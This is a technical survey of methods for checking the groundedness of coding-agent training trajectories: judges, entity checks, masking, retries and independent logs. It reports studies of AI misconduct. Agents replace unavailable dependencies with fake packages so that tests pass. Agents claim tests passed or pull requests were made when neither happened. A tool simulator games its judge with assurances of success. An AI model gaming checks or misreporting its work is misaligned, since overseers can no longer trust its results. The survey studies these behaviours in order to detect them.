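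Continuations that the curator did not edit get a gate value of 1 without a check. *From Patches to Trajectories* justifies skipping the check on the grounds that the teacher has seen only the visible prefix. This restriction rules out leakage from the patch, but the teacher can still guess.

The paper's pseudocode leaves a failed candidate in the pool with a score of zero, while its appendix removes the candidate. Removal is safer because, when no candidate makes any progress, P2T falls back on the highest-scoring one, and a failed edit left in the pool would tie with the unedited continuations.

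### Running the cheap check first

The entity check runs before the judge because it needs no model. The order does not affect which candidates pass, but a critic that stops at the first failure does not have to call the judge on candidates that fail the entity check.

P2T could avoid more wasted generation by moving the whole gate earlier. In the pseudocode, P2T runs the edited step and has the teacher write the rest of the ten-step window before it checks the edit, so it wastes up to nine further steps on each candidate that fails.

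### What the reported rates show

The entity check rejects 13.4% of edited candidates, and the judge also rejects 91% of those. Out of 1,000 edited candidates, that gives:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity check rejects | 122 | 12 | 134 |
| Entity check accepts | Not reported | Not reported | 866 |

The 134 failures occur even though the curator's instructions forbid names that have not appeared. Skipping the judge when a step fails the entity check would avoid about 13% of judge calls. P2T evidently did not always skip it, since the 91% figure requires the judge's verdict on steps that had already failed.

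The 12 candidates that fail only the entity check could be leaks that the judge missed or good steps that the rule blocks by mistake. For example, the rule might block a step that views a slightly wider range of lines, which the judge's instructions allow. The paper does not say how many were of each kind.

The number of candidates that only the judge rejects is missing too, so the gate's overall rejection rate could be 13.4% or higher. Without that number, the 91% is also hard to interpret. It would suggest that the two methods largely agree about which steps are bad if the judge rejected 10% of the steps that pass the entity check, but it would be weak evidence of agreement if the judge rejected 85% of them. Some agreement is inevitable, because one of the judge's four criteria repeats the entity check.

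### The moto bug, candidate by candidate

The bug is issue 6041 in moto's public tracker. Moto returned two rules where the user expected one, and the developers' patch changes one line.

By step 22, the agent had established the symptom, written a script that reproduced it, and seen that line 197 calls `_get_param('Filter')`. Four more facts in P2T's graph were then available:

- The neighbouring function reads its filters with a different helper.
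- `_get_param` looks for an exact key.
- The backend, the code that stores and retrieves the rules, passes the filter on to another function.
- The existing test cannot detect the bug, because it looks for one matching rule and never counts the results.

Left alone, the teacher investigated the backend. It correctly concluded that the backend skipped the filtering because the filter arrived empty. Without checking why the filter was empty, it then added a group ID to the backend's rule objects and changed the response template, which broke an existing test. Its main mistake was looking in the wrong place, and a groundedness critic would not have prevented that.

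P2T generated two continuations from step 22. The curator edited one step in each, both times targeting the fact about the neighbouring function.

| Candidate | Facts newly established | Gate | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unedited | Backend passes the filter on | 1, unchecked | 0.25 | 4,700 |
| B, unedited | Test cannot detect the bug; exact-key lookup | 1, unchecked | 0.58 | 8,700 |
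| A, edited | Neighbour's helper; what the helper does; other handlers use it | 1 | 0.70 | 4,300 |
| B, edited | Neighbour's helper; backend passes the filter on; backend skips an empty filter | 1 | 0.70 | 5,400 |

The edited step in A searches the neighbouring function, and it passed both checks. It established one of four available facts, which added 0.25. The teacher's own next steps added 0.20 and 0.25.

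The two edited candidates tied, so P2T took the shorter one. It kept the first four steps, ending with the search result, and regenerated the rest. More than half of the winning score therefore came from steps that P2T threw away. The paper states that both unedited candidates fell below the required score of about 0.5. This is wrong for B, but B was the longest and would have lost anyway.

Suppose the curator had aimed at the exact-key fact and written the unsupported sentence about `_get_param` matching keys exactly. The entity check would pass it, and the progress score would not penalise it because the fact was available at that point, so only the judge could reject it. The paper says the judge would do so, but the case is hypothetical and there is no logged verdict. The paper also gives no count of such judge-only rejections.

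The curator could lead the agent to the same fact honestly by having it search for the definition of `_get_param` and read it. The student would then see the evidence before the conclusion.

### Other ways to combine rules and models

P2T applies its rule to the agent's step, while *HyWe* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies one to the judge. Its agents complete web tasks by switching between search tools and a real browser. Model reviewers judge each finished trajectory, and a program searches the trajectory for every quotation in their judgements. If a quotation is missing, the judgement is void.

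Unlike P2T's gate, this guards against a judge that invents its evidence. It can't detect a judge that quotes a real passage and draws the wrong conclusion from it. A critic could use rules in both ways.

In *EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents answer questions about satellite images by calling tools that crop images, find objects or retrieve older pictures. A trajectory must first reach the predefined target answer. A model then audits it for internal consistency, correct tool use and grounding in the evidence. GPT-4.1 writes the trajectories and GPT-5.1 audits them, so the auditor is less likely to share the writer's blind spots than in P2T, where the teacher and judge run on the same model.

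After this audit, another model rewrites the reasoning in a standard format, and the trajectories go through a final review. GPT-4.1 reviewed the training set, using criteria distilled from human reviews, and removed 126 of 7,768 trajectories (1.6%). People reviewed the test set and removed 214 of 1,650 (13%). This eightfold gap suggests that the model kept many trajectories that a person would have removed, even allowing for the different mixes of questions in the two sets and the possibility that people were stricter because a test set needs to be cleaner.

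*RODS* (2026), which generates training tasks for tool-using agents, separates the work of its rules and its judge more clearly. One of three rule-based checks runs the reference tool calls again in a fresh environment to confirm that they work. A model then judges what is hard to express as rules, such as whether the reference calls do exactly what the user asked. This is a better use of a second check than having the judge repeat what a program has already tested.

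### Dropping a step, and why P2T forbids retries

P2T can drop a bad edit with little wasted work because it is still generating the trajectory and can continue from the same point with another candidate. If every edit fails and no unedited continuation scores highly enough, P2T takes the best unedited one. The gate therefore removes some guidance, but P2T loses the trajectory only if the unguided teacher goes on to fail the tests.

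Dropping a step from a finished trajectory is harder. If a critic deleted the search from the moto run, the agent would next discuss a helper it had never seen.

When an edit fails, the curator may not try again at the same position with the same target in that window. According to the paper, a curator with unlimited attempts could look for wording that hides the leak. Suppose the judge misses 10% of leaking edits and its errors are independent. A curator would then get a leak through 10% of the time with one attempt and 41% of the time with five. In practice a judge will often make the same mistake on similar wording, so the increase may be smaller. But if the curator could read the judge's reasons, it would learn which phrases to avoid.

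The ban still lets the curator target the same fact in the other continuation, as it did in the moto run, or in the next window. These attempts at least start from a different point, where the agent may have seen more evidence.

### Retrying with feedback

Ma and colleagues allow retries. When the auditor rejects a trajectory, it returns structured feedback, and the agent tries to repair its work. The feedback may suggest which tools to use but must not reveal the answer. The process stops after three rounds.

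These retries are less risky than the ones P2T forbids, because the agent can collect the missing evidence. For example, if it claimed that a flood damaged twelve buildings without comparing images from before and after, it can make that comparison. A curator that only rewords its claim adds no evidence. It would be reasonable to allow a retry only if it produces a new tool result that bears on the claim.

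Even successful retries can leave redundant tool calls in the training data. The EO-Gym trajectories contain a median of three tool calls, but some have as many as 46. The longest come mainly from repair loops, and the dataset keeps their redundant calls. A student that imitates them may learn to make unnecessary calls.

*RODS* is stricter. It rewrites a rejected example once, has the judge evaluate the new version, and drops it permanently if it fails again.

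Kamelhar's method for incident reports also limits its retries. It can rewrite the report or collect more evidence, and if the evidence is still too weak when the retries run out, it returns the report with a warning. An engineer can then read the report with caution. A warning on a training example has no effect unless the training program acts on it, so a dataset builder would have to remove or mask the example.

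### Rewriting the reasoning and checking it again

While Cai and colleagues generate a trajectory, a controller with a private plan tells the agent whether it has finished each phase of the task. A filter removes the plan's vocabulary from these messages, but the agent's reasoning can still reveal that it is receiving guidance. When a step leaks in this way, they often rewrite it.

The system logs which message reached which step, so the reviewers have a record of where leakage could have entered. The repair then works as follows:

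1. The reviewers mark the steps whose reasoning shows signs of guidance.
2. A model rewrites the reasoning in those steps. It may not change any fact or decision, and the new text must fit the steps around it.
3. The reviewers check the rewritten steps.
4. They use the message log to look for remaining traces, and order a second rewrite if they find any.
5. They discard the trajectory if the leakage is pervasive.

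A final check confirms that the agent completed the task and that the evidence supports its work.

Rewriting has the same weakness as the hints described earlier, because it changes the explanation but keeps the action. Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by also checking some decisions. In one kind of task, the agent should try searching first and switch to the browser only when search falls short. For example, a user might want current vote counts on a proposal, but search returns only titles and discussions. The reviewers discard the trajectory if the rewritten reasoning does not show that this shortfall caused the switch. However, a model wrote that reasoning afterwards, so the check establishes only that the record justifies the switch, not what prompted it.

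The ban on changing facts also limits what rewriting can repair. Rewriting can remove a mention of the controller, but if a later step depends on an invented fact, the agent needs new evidence.

The researchers ran 25,662 tasks and kept 3,735 trajectories, or 14.6%. The losses include failed tasks and duplicates, so this rate does not measure leakage.

### Masking a step from the loss

A trainer can also keep a bad step in the transcript without teaching the student to write it. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, do this for steps that cause tool errors. Let mₜ be 0 for such a step and 1 for any other, and let *M* be the number of steps with mₜ = 1. The loss for one trajectory is then:

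L(θ) = −(1/M) · Σ mₜ · log π_θ(yₜ | hₜ)

For example, suppose an agent requests lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file and the tool returns an error. The bad request and the error stay in the student's context, but the student trains only on what the agent does next, so it can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

A program finds these steps by searching the tool outputs for error messages. It ignores errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, since a failing test is often the intended result. The method seems to help, as the two student models that Tao and colleagues trained scored about two points lower without it.

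Error messages reveal few ungrounded claims. If the agent writes that `_get_param` converts keys to lower case, no tool returns an error. A trainer could use a groundedness critic's verdicts to set mₜ, but masking works less well for claims than for tool errors. After a tool error, the student can see from the message that the previous step was wrong, whereas an invented claim may go uncorrected for the rest of the run. If the agent then plans a fix around the supposed conversion, the student still learns to build on a claim without evidence unless the trainer also masks the later steps that depend on the claim.

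Masking a whole step can also discard useful training data, because the step may contain a sensible search after an unsupported sentence. Since the loss is a sum over tokens, a trainer could mask only that sentence if the critic identifies its exact words.

A program can fix some simple errors before they reach the transcript. Tao and colleagues automatically correct malformed requests, for example by shortening a line range to fit the file. In a test on 100 tasks, this reduced the average run from 66.6 turns to 62.5, but the share of runs that produced usable trajectories rose only from 29% to 30%, a difference of one task.

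### Discarding the whole trajectory

*AgentOmnia* describes the simplest policy, discarding any trajectory with a violation. Each trajectory must pass an evidence check, a check for jumps in reasoning, and a check for steps that contradict earlier ones. Discarding the whole trajectory avoids leaving a bad step as context for later ones or having a model invent a new explanation.

This policy discards many long runs. If 2% of steps contain an ungrounded claim, independently of one another, only 30% of 60-step trajectories will be clean. The critic's own mistakes add up in the same way. If it judges steps one at a time and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones, it will discard 45% of the clean 60-step trajectories. Short runs pass more often, so the remaining data will lean towards easy tasks, a bias that test-pass filtering already has.

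Cai and colleagues avoid some of this waste by splitting each trajectory wherever the agent switches between search and browser. Each segment becomes a separate training example, with the earlier steps as context. If nothing the agent did in a browser segment required a browser, the reviewers drop that segment and can keep the others. A coding trajectory could be split similarly, for example between the investigation and the fix, but if the investigation contains a false claim, the fix may depend on it.

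## How critics pass bad steps and reject good ones

A critic's false acceptances put ungrounded claims into the training data, and its false rejections throw away good work. Masking, retrying and discarding all depend on the critic's verdicts, so its mistakes carry over into the dataset.

### Judges that are too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much a model judge can favour the agent. They compared the claims in each agent's final report with the log of its tool calls, using SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions also used in the FaithDetector study. A rule handled claims that named a file or command. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judged the claims that the rule could not settle, about half of the total. Without seeing Haiku's verdicts, the researchers then checked 99 of these claims by hand to see whether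 any action in the log supported them.

| | Haiku: supported | Haiku: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

Haiku caught only 26 of the 63 unsupported claims. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, and Haiku's errors favoured the agent by 37 to 7.

The logs often showed plenty of activity related to the unsupported claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only read files and run text searches over the tests. Another said it had created a pull request, but the log showed only commands that inspected an automated build and read some files. A judge that looks for relevant activity in the log will find some in both cases.

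These figures probably overstate the problem for critics in general, because Haiku is a small model and the rule had already removed the easiest claims. The researchers also sampled claims from each of Haiku's verdict categories, so the share it accepted and the share of bad claims it caught both depend partly on the mix they chose. A more reliable figure is the number of accepted claims that the human coder found support for, which was only 29 of 66. FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims, but it used a much stronger model, a broader mix of claims and a different standard of support, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

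The best remedy is to check the judge's accuracy on hand-labelled steps from the same kind of data before trusting it. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that takes less work. It damages good trajectories in nine ways, such as swapping one tool's name for another, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. But planted faults can make a judge look better than it is, as Mohammadi's results on early stops showed.

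Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it. A judge required to name the test command behind "All tests pass" would have found none in the log.

### Steps that the critic never reads

P2T's gate does not check the teacher's own steps, even those written after an edit, because the teacher sees only the visible prefix. *From Patches to Trajectories* calls such steps "by construction on-prefix".

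If *p* is the hidden patch, this means that the teacher's choice of step *y* satisfies:

π_T(y | h, p) = π_T(y | h)

Given the prefix, the patch has no further influence on what the teacher writes. But the equation can hold even when the prefix doesn't support the teacher's claims, because the teacher also draws on what it learned in training, which may include an old version of moto's source code or a wrong guess about it.

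The published moto run contains an apparent example. The curator's search had just shown that the neighbouring function calls `_filters_from_querystring`. The teacher then wrote that this helper uses `_get_multi_param`, and in the same step asked to open the file that defines the helper. P2T counts the facts about the helper as established only after that file view. The paper prints the steps in shortened form, so the full message may have been more tentative, or an earlier output might have shown the name. If neither is true, P2T's own entity check would have rejected the step had it covered the teacher's writing. The student learns from this step to describe a function before reading it.

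Ordinary agent runs contain many errors of this general kind. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collects human annotations of errors in 148 agent runs. In one coding run, the agent decided that a variable did not seem to contain file paths, and the annotator noted that the agent had no evidence for this and had not looked further. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 67.7% of 2,790 research runs. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports hallucinations in 52.4% to 81.0% of runs on industrial tasks, depending on the model.

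Those counts come from other tasks and include errors other than unsupported claims. AgentOmnia's evidence check, which is closer to a groundedness critic, rejected only 1.55% to 4.16% of unguided runs. The rate for P2T's teachers could therefore be anywhere in a wide range, and the paper does not measure it.

Even a low rate of ungrounded claims would matter because few steps are checked. P2T edits at most one step in each ten-step candidate and normally keeps the first five, so at most a fifth of the steps in the finished trajectory have passed a check. With the Qwen teacher, the average trajectory has about 73 steps, which leaves at least 58 unchecked. If each of those had an independent 1% chance of containing an ungrounded claim, 44% of trajectories would have at least one.

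P2T could check every step it keeps by adding about five judge calls per window, far fewer than the verifier for graph facts may already need. The entity check would add almost no compute. If a teacher's step failed a check, P2T could mask the unsupported sentence from the loss instead of removing the candidate, as long as no later step relied on that sentence.

### Judges that share the teacher's errors

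P2T's judge runs on the same model as its teacher, so the two can share a misconception. Suppose the model has learned from other web libraries that functions like `_get_param` convert keys to lower case. The teacher may wrongly state this as a fact about moto, and the judge may accept it as an obvious inference.

Most research on related judges has tested whether they give higher marks to text from their own model family, with mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged customer-service dialogues, and each gave its largest advantage to its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such effect in three model families after it subtracted human scores and the preferences of unrelated judges. Neither result settles whether a judge overlooks its own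 family's unsupported claims, because a judge without this bias can still share the misconception behind a claim.

Asking the same judge several times does little to correct a misconception that its calls share. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of bad steps with 90% probability because they are convincing, and accepts the rest with 1% probability. A single call then accepts 9.9% of bad steps, and a majority vote over three calls accepts 9.7%. If the errors were independent across calls, the vote would cut the rate to 2.7%.

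A judge from another model family should help, though according to the same paper, an answer that fools one judge tends to fool others too. Rule checks are a useful addition because they do not depend on a model's knowledge. A dataset builder can also compare suspicious claims with the repository, as long as this check can only reject steps. A false claim about `_get_param` would fail that check even if both models found it plausible.

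### Rewording until the judge accepts

A generator that can retry has another way past the judge. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives how often a process that retries until acceptance ends in a mistake. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is sound and the judge accepts it, and *b* the probability that it is unsound and the judge accepts it. If the attempts are independent, the accepted one is unsound with probability:

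q = b / (a + b)

Suppose a curator leaks in 30% of its edits, and the judge accepts 10% of leaking edits and 90% of sound ones. Then *b* is 0.03, *a* is 0.63, and *q*, the share of accepted edits that leak, is about 4.5%. About half of trajectories with 15 accepted edits would contain at least one leak, since 1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁵ is 0.50.

In this calculation, retrying does not lower the quality of accepted steps, because *q* is the same after one attempt or ten. Retrying becomes dangerous when the curator targets a claim before the run has produced the evidence for it. No wording of the claim is then sound, so *a* is zero, *q* is 1, and every acceptance is a mistake. A curator that keeps trying will eventually get a bad step accepted. P2T's ban on retries reduces this risk, although the curator can still try for the same fact from another point in the run.

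The problem gets worse if the generator learns from the judge's verdicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to evade the detector. The paper cites Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulates tool outputs learned to add assurances of success. The model's judge scores rose, but its predictions were no more accurate.

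A team can create the same pressure by hand if it keeps adjusting the curator's prompt until more edits pass. The pass rate could then rise because the edits are better supported by evidence, or because the critic misses more of the unsupported ones. To tell which, the team needs human labels, or at least a second judge, not used to tune the generator.

### Finding errors in long transcripts

A judge that reads a whole trajectory also has to find the bad step in it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this task, using 693 runs from seven agent systems. Of these runs, 443 ended in a wrong but plausible answer. Each model had to name the first step that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer.

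The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that step in 41.1% of the flawed runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to find. The paper's results table shows that the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on these errors and the best reached 19.4%, although the abstract gives 11.6% as the best model's score.

Accuracy fell as runs got longer, averaging 29.9% across three models on runs of up to five steps and 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. Part of this drop occurs because a longer run has more steps that a model could wrongly pick. Runs in this benchmark average only 7.6 steps, while the coding runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) on the difficult SWE-Bench Pro tasks average 119.7.

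TRAIL uses much longer records. Its coding logs average about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models tested could not take them as input. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.0% on these logs and 18.3% on logs from research tasks, on a measure that requires both the right location and the right type of error. The logs are raw system records with a lot of formatting, so a cleaned transcript would be easier to read. P2T's trajectories are also much shorter, averaging about 64,000 tokens.

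Both benchmarks probably make judges look worse than they would be as groundedness critics. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four model judges fully agreed, which left the harder cases. Their task also requires judges to identify which error caused the failure, whereas a critic only has to notice an unsupported claim. In TRAIL, formatting mistakes and ignored instructions make up about 42% of the errors. All the models did comparatively well at recognising unsupported statements.

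The models in these tests are also old. A newer paper, *FALAT* (2026), presents a method that finds the source of a failure by following the dependencies between steps. The method identified the exact step in 46.0% of one set of runs and 29.1% of a harder set, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o judge never identified the exact step in 143 TRAIL runs, and came within two steps in 18% of them. Always choosing the middle step produced more exact matches. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the judge received only each step's name, status and attributes.

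FaithDetector is better evidence of what current models can do, and it was far more accurate than these benchmarks would suggest. However, it was given the report's claims and did not have to find them in the middle of a run. *CodeTracer* (2026) offers a closer test for future critics, with step-level error labels on 4,354 coding runs. Some of these runs use Qwen3-Coder-480B or the OpenHands agent program, both of which P2T also uses.

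In AgentHallu, judging one step at a time raised three models' average accuracy from 24.3% to 36.6% but used nearly three times as many input tokens. The token count grows quickly with the length of the run. A judge that rereads the whole prefix before each of 73 steps in a 64,000-token run processes about 2.3 million tokens in total. Caching the repeated text reduces the computation, and so does retrieving only the tool outputs that bear on each claim. But if retrieval misses the relevant output, the judge will reject a grounded claim.

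The entity check has no trouble reading a long transcript, but it becomes more lenient as the set of accepted names grows.

### How small error rates add up

Checking every claim closes the gap in coverage, but false rejections then add up over a run, as noted earlier. FaithDetector's results give an idea of the scale. It wrongly flags 2.24% of faithful claims. Let *f* be this rate. If a pipeline discards a run whenever the critic flags any claim, and the errors are independent, it loses this share of fully grounded runs with *n* claims:

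1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Claims in the run | Grounded runs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 100 | 90% |

The rate comes from final reports that average just under six labelled claims, so applying it to whole trajectories gives only a rough estimate. A weaker judge would do much worse. Haiku rejected 7 of the 36 supported claims in the SWE-chat sample. At that rate, only about 12% of runs with ten claims, all of them grounded, would pass.

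The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A critic that flags the ordinary effects of a successful command will do so often in runs that install a lot of software, and rarely in others. A grounded run with 50 claims would get 1.12 false alarms on average. If these came in groups of five, about 22% of such runs would contain a false alarm, compared with 68% if the errors were independent. Clustering therefore means that far fewer grounded runs are rejected, but the rejected runs are concentrated in particular kinds of work.

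Discarding whole runs makes the remaining data cleaner. At FaithDetector's rates, a 50-claim run with exactly one ungrounded claim would pass 4% of the time, compared with 32% for a fully grounded run. If the two kinds were equally common, 88% of the runs that passed would be fully grounded, but the filter would have discarded 82% of all runs.

Allowing one flagged claim per run would keep 69% of the grounded runs but also 38% of the runs with one ungrounded claim, which loses most of the benefit of filtering. It is usually better to mask only the flagged claims and any later steps that depend on them, because most of the grounded claims then stay in the training data.

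P2T largely avoids this build-up because each false rejection removes only one edited candidate. Its narrow coverage means that it misses ordinary hallucinations, but also that the judge's errors do less damage to long trajectories.

### The bias towards short and terse runs

Discarding whole runs tilts the data towards short runs and easy tasks, as noted earlier. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models gave longer answers to harder problems, measured by pass rate.

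Runs on the same task can also differ in how much the agent writes. Suppose two agents make the same searches and the same edit, but one makes 20 claims and the other makes 60. If every claim is grounded, the run with 20 claims passes FaithDetector's test 64% of the time and the run with 60 passes 26% of the time. Filtering would therefore favour the agent that explains less, even though both did the task equally well.

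A student trained on that data may learn to leave out its reasoning, which would lower its rate of ungrounded claims without improving its investigation. In the unguided moto run, the teacher produced an empty thought just before it moved to the wrong layer of the code. No groundedness critic could fault an empty thought, because it makes no claim.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports mention only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A critic that checks only what the agent says won't flag the omissions. Hedging can also get past such a critic, because an agent that writes "this might be related" at every step rarely says anything the critic can reject.

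*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places, when in one of them it had added only the supporting import. A good correction keeps the claim about the other six and flags the missing one. Deleting the whole claim would also pass a critic, but it would discard a true account of most of the work.

The study proposes testing for this by keeping the record of the work fixed and scoring three reports on it, one overstated, one accurate and one excessively hedged. A critic that gives the accurate and hedged reports the same score needs a second measure, such as whether the agent states the findings that its next action depends on. Dataset builders can also compare how many runs pass the filter at each length and number of claims, and sample more long runs if the filter has removed too many of them.

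## When the tool record itself is false

Every groundedness critic assumes that the recorded tool outputs are genuine and that they describe the repository correctly. In the earlier notation, the repository's real state *r* must be in the set of states that the evidence leaves possible:

r ∈ σ(Eₜ)

A false output can remove the real state from that set. Suppose an agent working on the moto bug edits the wrong function and reruns its reproduction script, and the transcript shows the script returning one rule, as the user wanted. The agent writes that the filter now works. The entity check finds every name, and the judge rules that the output supports the claim. If the script actually returned two rules, the claim is false, but even a perfect critic would accept it because nothing in the transcript reveals the error.

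### Observations written by a model

The tool record can easily be false in datasets where a model writes the tool results. Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing invented file contents with the real ones. They can do this even for code the agent writes, because their model invents a development history for an existing repository.

The agent's reasoning stays as the model wrote it, so a thought may still describe the invented version of a file. The model works from a list of the file's real classes and functions, which makes this less likely. The simulated agents have only read and write tools, so their transcripts contain no test results, which would be much harder to correct without running the code.

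Zeng and colleagues leave tool outputs out of the loss, but this does not solve the problem, because the student still learns the agent's responses to them. If a simulated test passes after a bad edit, the agent can reasonably conclude that the edit worked, but the student also learns to make bad edits like it. Some noise seems tolerable in pretraining, since training on these transcripts gave a slightly higher score on a test of basic agent skills than training on the raw code of the same repositories (30.10 against 29.02).

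*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models trained to simulate tools, including terminals and software repositories. During reinforcement learning, the simulator learned to raise its judge scores with the assurances of success mentioned earlier, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Such phrases are particularly bad for a groundedness critic because they give an agent the evidence it needs to claim success.

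The Qwen Team found three countermeasures effective. Executable checks supply a tenth of the reward, and the judge sees only the text marked as the prediction. The judge also requires an exact match for predictable content, such as the result of a calculation, so praise in that content earns no reward.

For files that the run did not create, the scoring rules require only the right format and plausible contents, not an exact match, because a simulator cannot know their actual text. A made-up version of `_get_param` that converts keys to lower case could meet that standard, and an agent that read it could describe it accurately. The best model scored 68.49 out of 100 on software engineering, and factuality was the weakest of the five qualities the judges rated. SWE-World avoids this problem by running real file operations.

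*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a simulator that consults traces of real tool use and must cite the ones it relied on for each output. A critic could use these citations to reject outputs with no basis in a real trace. But an output with a valid citation can still be wrong, because a trace of a similar command does not establish what this particular code would print.

False observations can be useful in training. The Qwen Team trained search agents in fictional worlds, so they had to rely on the search results instead of memory. Search agents trained in controlled simulations scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. The invented facts had no real counterparts, so the agents were unlikely to confuse them with real knowledge. But a transcript that shows the wrong contents for a real moto file could teach a student false facts about moto.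 An invented library would be safer for teaching the student to read code before describing it.

Gurram's pilot found that agents invented tool results about as often with simulated tools as with real ones, but this doesn't show whether the simulated results are true.

### Errors in the saved transcript

The program that runs the agent usually writes the transcript too, so a transcript can be wrong even when every tool is real. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 365 unaltered records with an independent log and found 33 that would mislead a reader.

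Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls with invalid arguments could go unrecorded in the same way. These two problems affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Gaps like these are more likely to make a critic reject a grounded claim than accept an ungrounded one. If the agent writes that it is allowed to send only one call at a time, it is relying on a message it received, but the critic cannot find that message in the record.

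Altered or invented entries are more serious, because they can support false claims. Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice such changes by giving them clean records and deliberately altered copies:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

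A judge that reads only the transcript is therefore a poor safeguard against a false one. The experiment does not show how often transcripts are altered in practice. Dataset builders who run their own agents have little reason to suspect tampering, so software bugs are probably the bigger risk for them. The same is not true of transcripts collected from other people.

An accurate record can also contain too little information to settle a claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* started from 395 disputed claims and left 56 unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work.

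### Real test results from a fake dependency

An agent can also produce a genuine but misleading output by changing what the tool measures. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that prepare a repository so that its tests can run. The test repositories required a package that the agents could not obtain, for example because it was on a company's internal server. The agents typically tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a replacement with the same name. It was then true that the tests passed, but the repository still did not work with its actual dependency.

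With no countermeasures, this happened in all 16 runs for each of two models. Matter then tried several ways of preventing it:

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs with a fake package | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs with a fake package |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A general policy against gaming tests, plus the tool | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
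| The policy with an explicit ban on replacement packages, plus the tool | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| A direct ban in the prompt | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| A direct ban, the tool, and an automatic stop after a report | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The explicit ban made the largest difference, but Qwen also needed a way to stop. With only the ban in its prompt, it kept working in the other 13 runs until it reached the step limit. None of these measures prevented the agents from setting up a control repository whose dependencies were available.

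The same approach was less reliable in existing setup systems. In one, Repo2Run, all 16 runs still ended with passing tests after Matter added the ban and a way to report problems. That number fell to zero only after Matter also changed how the agent called its tools and replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests.

The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates do not show how common fake packages are in ordinary work. In a separate experiment, Matter removed components from three real repositories but left them available from public sources. The agent restored all three correctly.

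If the agent creates the fake package during the recorded run, a careful critic can catch it, because the transcript includes the command that writes the package. The critic has to connect that command to a test result that may come many steps later, without being misled by the agent's explanation. One agent had acknowledged the ban, but wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

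The problem is harder to detect if a setup agent creates the fake package before the coding agent starts. Every trajectory from that environment then contains genuine test results that depend on the fake package, and a critic has no evidence of the fake unless the coding agent happens to open the package.

### Keeping a separate log

To check the agent program's transcript, Dai and colleagues kept a log that the program could not edit. One part recorded messages to and from the model, and the other recorded which processes started and which files changed. They looked for entries that appeared in the log or the transcript but not in both.

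In a test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The rules need some tuning for each transcript format. On an earlier set, they wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added more exceptions for text that the agent program legitimately writes.

A checksum from the agent program shows only whether the transcript has changed since the program wrote it, not whether the transcript was true. In one test, the program wrote 28 false records, and all of them passed verification against its own checksums.

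Logs should cover processes as well as messages. In 11 runs, the model and the transcript received the same false test result, so the model's account matched the transcript. The exit code of the test process, which indicates whether the program succeeded, exposed the error every time.

The log keeps only the exit code of a run's last tool call, because the output never goes back to the model. Whoever controls the log could also rewrite it, although the model provider's copies of the messages offer a further check. And because the log can only establish what happened, it would record a simulator's invented output, or a test that passed because of a fake package, like any other result.

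None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A dataset builder would therefore have to add one, which would take a modest amount of storage, about one to three times the size of the transcripts.

### Running the commands again

Re-execution tests the outputs directly. In a strict version, replaying the agent's edits from the original commit must produce the same files, and rerunning its commands in the same directory must produce the same output, byte for byte. A false test result from a simulator would fail the second requirement.

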